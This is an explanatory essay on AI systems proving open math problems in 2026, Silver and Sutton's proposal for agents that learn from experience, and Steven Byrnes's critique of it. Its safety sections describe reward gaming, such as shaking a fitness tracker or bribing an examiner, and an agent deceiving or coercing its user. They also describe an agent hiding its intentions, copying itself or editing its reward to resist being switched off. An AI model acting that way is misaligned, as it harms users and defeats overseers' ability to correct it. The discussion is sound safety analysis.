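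In November 2026, AI systems helped settle several famous open problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of volunteers compiled the proof's 17 million lines of Lean and certified it within a day. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

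Bauschard (2026) notes in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs that same week, five hours apart, that VP is not equal to VNP. This 47-year-old conjecture in computer science is that some polynomials are easy to define but take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to compute. Anthropic's proof, also in Lean, is credited to a Claude model, according to Linford (2026) in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*.

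Two other results came earlier in the month. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written version is 1,147 pages long, and Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in three days.

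These results are strong evidence that a system can learn from human text and still go beyond human knowledge. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and it helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. In 2025, Silver and Sutton had used new theorems as an example of what existing human data can't provide.

But the proofs don't show that human text was sufficient. Silver and Sutton's argument is about imitation, and the models may have learned a great deal from RL on problems with checkable answers. If so, the proofs are also evidence for learning from experience. They are little evidence for or against Sutton's claim that the world is too big to simulate, because he had already treated mathematics as a special case.

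To judge how much RL contributed, researchers would need to know how the companies trained these models. A Lean file establishes that a theorem is true, but contains no record of the model's training. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally acknowledged using RL without publishing how much they use, which problems they train on, or what a model could do beforehand. DeepSeek gave far more detail about R1-Zero, including the number of training steps, the number of questions in each step and the model's score before RL. The best test would be to give a model the same open problems, with the same number of attempts, before and after RL.

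### What Silver and Sutton say about safety

Before it receives any reward, a language model learns how people usually behave. An agent that starts from random parameters and learns only by reinforcement learning lacks this background, so its aims depend entirely on the reward and on how the agent learns to pursue it.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this kind of AI would increase some risks. People would have fewer opportunities to step in when an agent acts by itself for months towards a distant goal. Its reasoning could also be harder to follow, partly because Silver and Sutton want agents to find better mediums for thought than human language, which they think is very unlikely to be the most efficient. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from human text, produced reasoning that was hard to read.

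They also expect three safety benefits:

- An agent that keeps learning can adapt when circumstances change, and can notice when its behaviour upsets people.
- People can correct a badly chosen reward over time.
- Experiments in the physical world take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Silver and Sutton's third point is plausible, but it counts against their other predictions. If drug trials slow an agent's self-improvement, they also slow the discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope for. The point would apply much less to agents that learn in simulated worlds, as Ineffable's reportedly will.

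For the second, they sketch a system with two levels. A neural network combines measurements from the world into a reward, and the agent learns to maximize it. The user says how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the network to increase that satisfaction. In symbols, with φ for the network's parameters:

- lower level: the agent chooses its policy π to maximize the total reward r_φ
- upper level: the system chooses φ to maximize the user's satisfaction with what π does

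Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the first version of the reward is one point for every thousand steps on a fitness tracker and one for every hour of sleep. Three plans might then score as follows:

| Agent's plan for one day | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a long walk | 10,000 | 8 | 18 |
| Pressure the user into running for hours | 35,000 | 6 | 41 |
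| Attach the tracker to a machine that shakes it | 100,000 | 8 | 108 |

The agent would prefer the third plan, then the second. If the user complains of exhaustion, the upper level can give steps less weight, and the agent will stop pressing for long runs. If the user finds the tracker on the machine, the system can correct that too. The method depends on the user noticing the problem and the agent allowing the correction.

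### Byrnes's criticism of the reward proposal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on RL agents of this kind, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a sufficiently capable agent would not allow it. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of powerful AI, but expects their plan to produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die.

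He starts with specification gaming, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by driving its burning boat in circles instead of finishing the race. The tracker on the shaking machine is a version of one of Byrnes's examples. In another, an agent rewarded for a student's Spanish results five years later could bribe or threaten the examiner.

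A correct reward would not remove the danger, because an agent that plans ahead relies on its learned estimate of how good an outcome will be, and that estimate can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because they judge in advance that taking it would be bad, and so never receives the high reward that might change their mind. An agent could similarly decide to protect its current goals from its designers. Once the agent has copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward, it is too late for a correction.

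Designers now deal with such failures by switching the system off, changing the reward and retraining it. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. It would stop working once an agent could foresee that its designers might switch it off, because it could then hide its intentions or make itself hard to stop, just as it would plan around any other obstacle. Silver and Sutton list the ability to adapt as a safety benefit, but an agent that can learn to work around broken equipment may also be able to work around an off switch.

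Byrnes doesn't think the upper level solves this. If every available combination of measurements leads a capable agent to dangerous behaviour, choosing among the combinations doesn't help. If the user's satisfaction is itself the reward, the agent can increase it by deceiving or coercing the user.

Limiting the agent to short-term rewards might make elaborate schemes less attractive, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks that a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it yet. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems is unlikely to be enough.

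Good evidence supports the first part of his argument. Systems often exploit mistakes in a reward, as DeepSeek found when a model's helpfulness score rose while its programming got worse. His prediction about far more capable agents is harder to test because none exist, so it rests on reasoning about how they would plan. He seems too confident when he calls hidden indifference all but certain unless new techniques are developed. Even so, he has found a real gap in Silver and Sutton's proposal. They say that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error, but they don't explain what would happen if an agent resisted.

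### Replies and the role of human text

Silver has been more cautious than Byrnes's criticism might suggest. In a podcast Byrnes quotes, Silver said he did not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. He also argued that an agent that understood people's distress could change course before it did much harm. Byrnes replies that an agent can understand distress without caring about it.

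Sutton answered Byrnes on the social network X in April 2025. Elsewhere he has questioned whether people need to control AI's goals so closely. At a 2023 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said there was no need to presume that letting AI set its own goals would be catastrophic, since people with different goals manage to live together. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he made a similar case for "decentralized cooperation" between people and AI.

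Byrnes responds that Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have gained from trading peacefully with the people who lived there, but many found that they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land. Cooperation between people with different goals is safest when neither side can easily overpower the other, and Sutton's comparison doesn't show that this would be true of people and superhuman AI.

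Byrnes is less worried about 2025-era language models. He thinks their apparent kindness is some evidence of genuinely good behaviour, because they inherit most of their habits from people's writing. He also thinks the small but growing share of their abilities that comes from RL is already bringing a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour. If he is right, human text contributes to safety as well as ability, and developers could lose some of that protection by relying more on RL, even if they keep training on human text.
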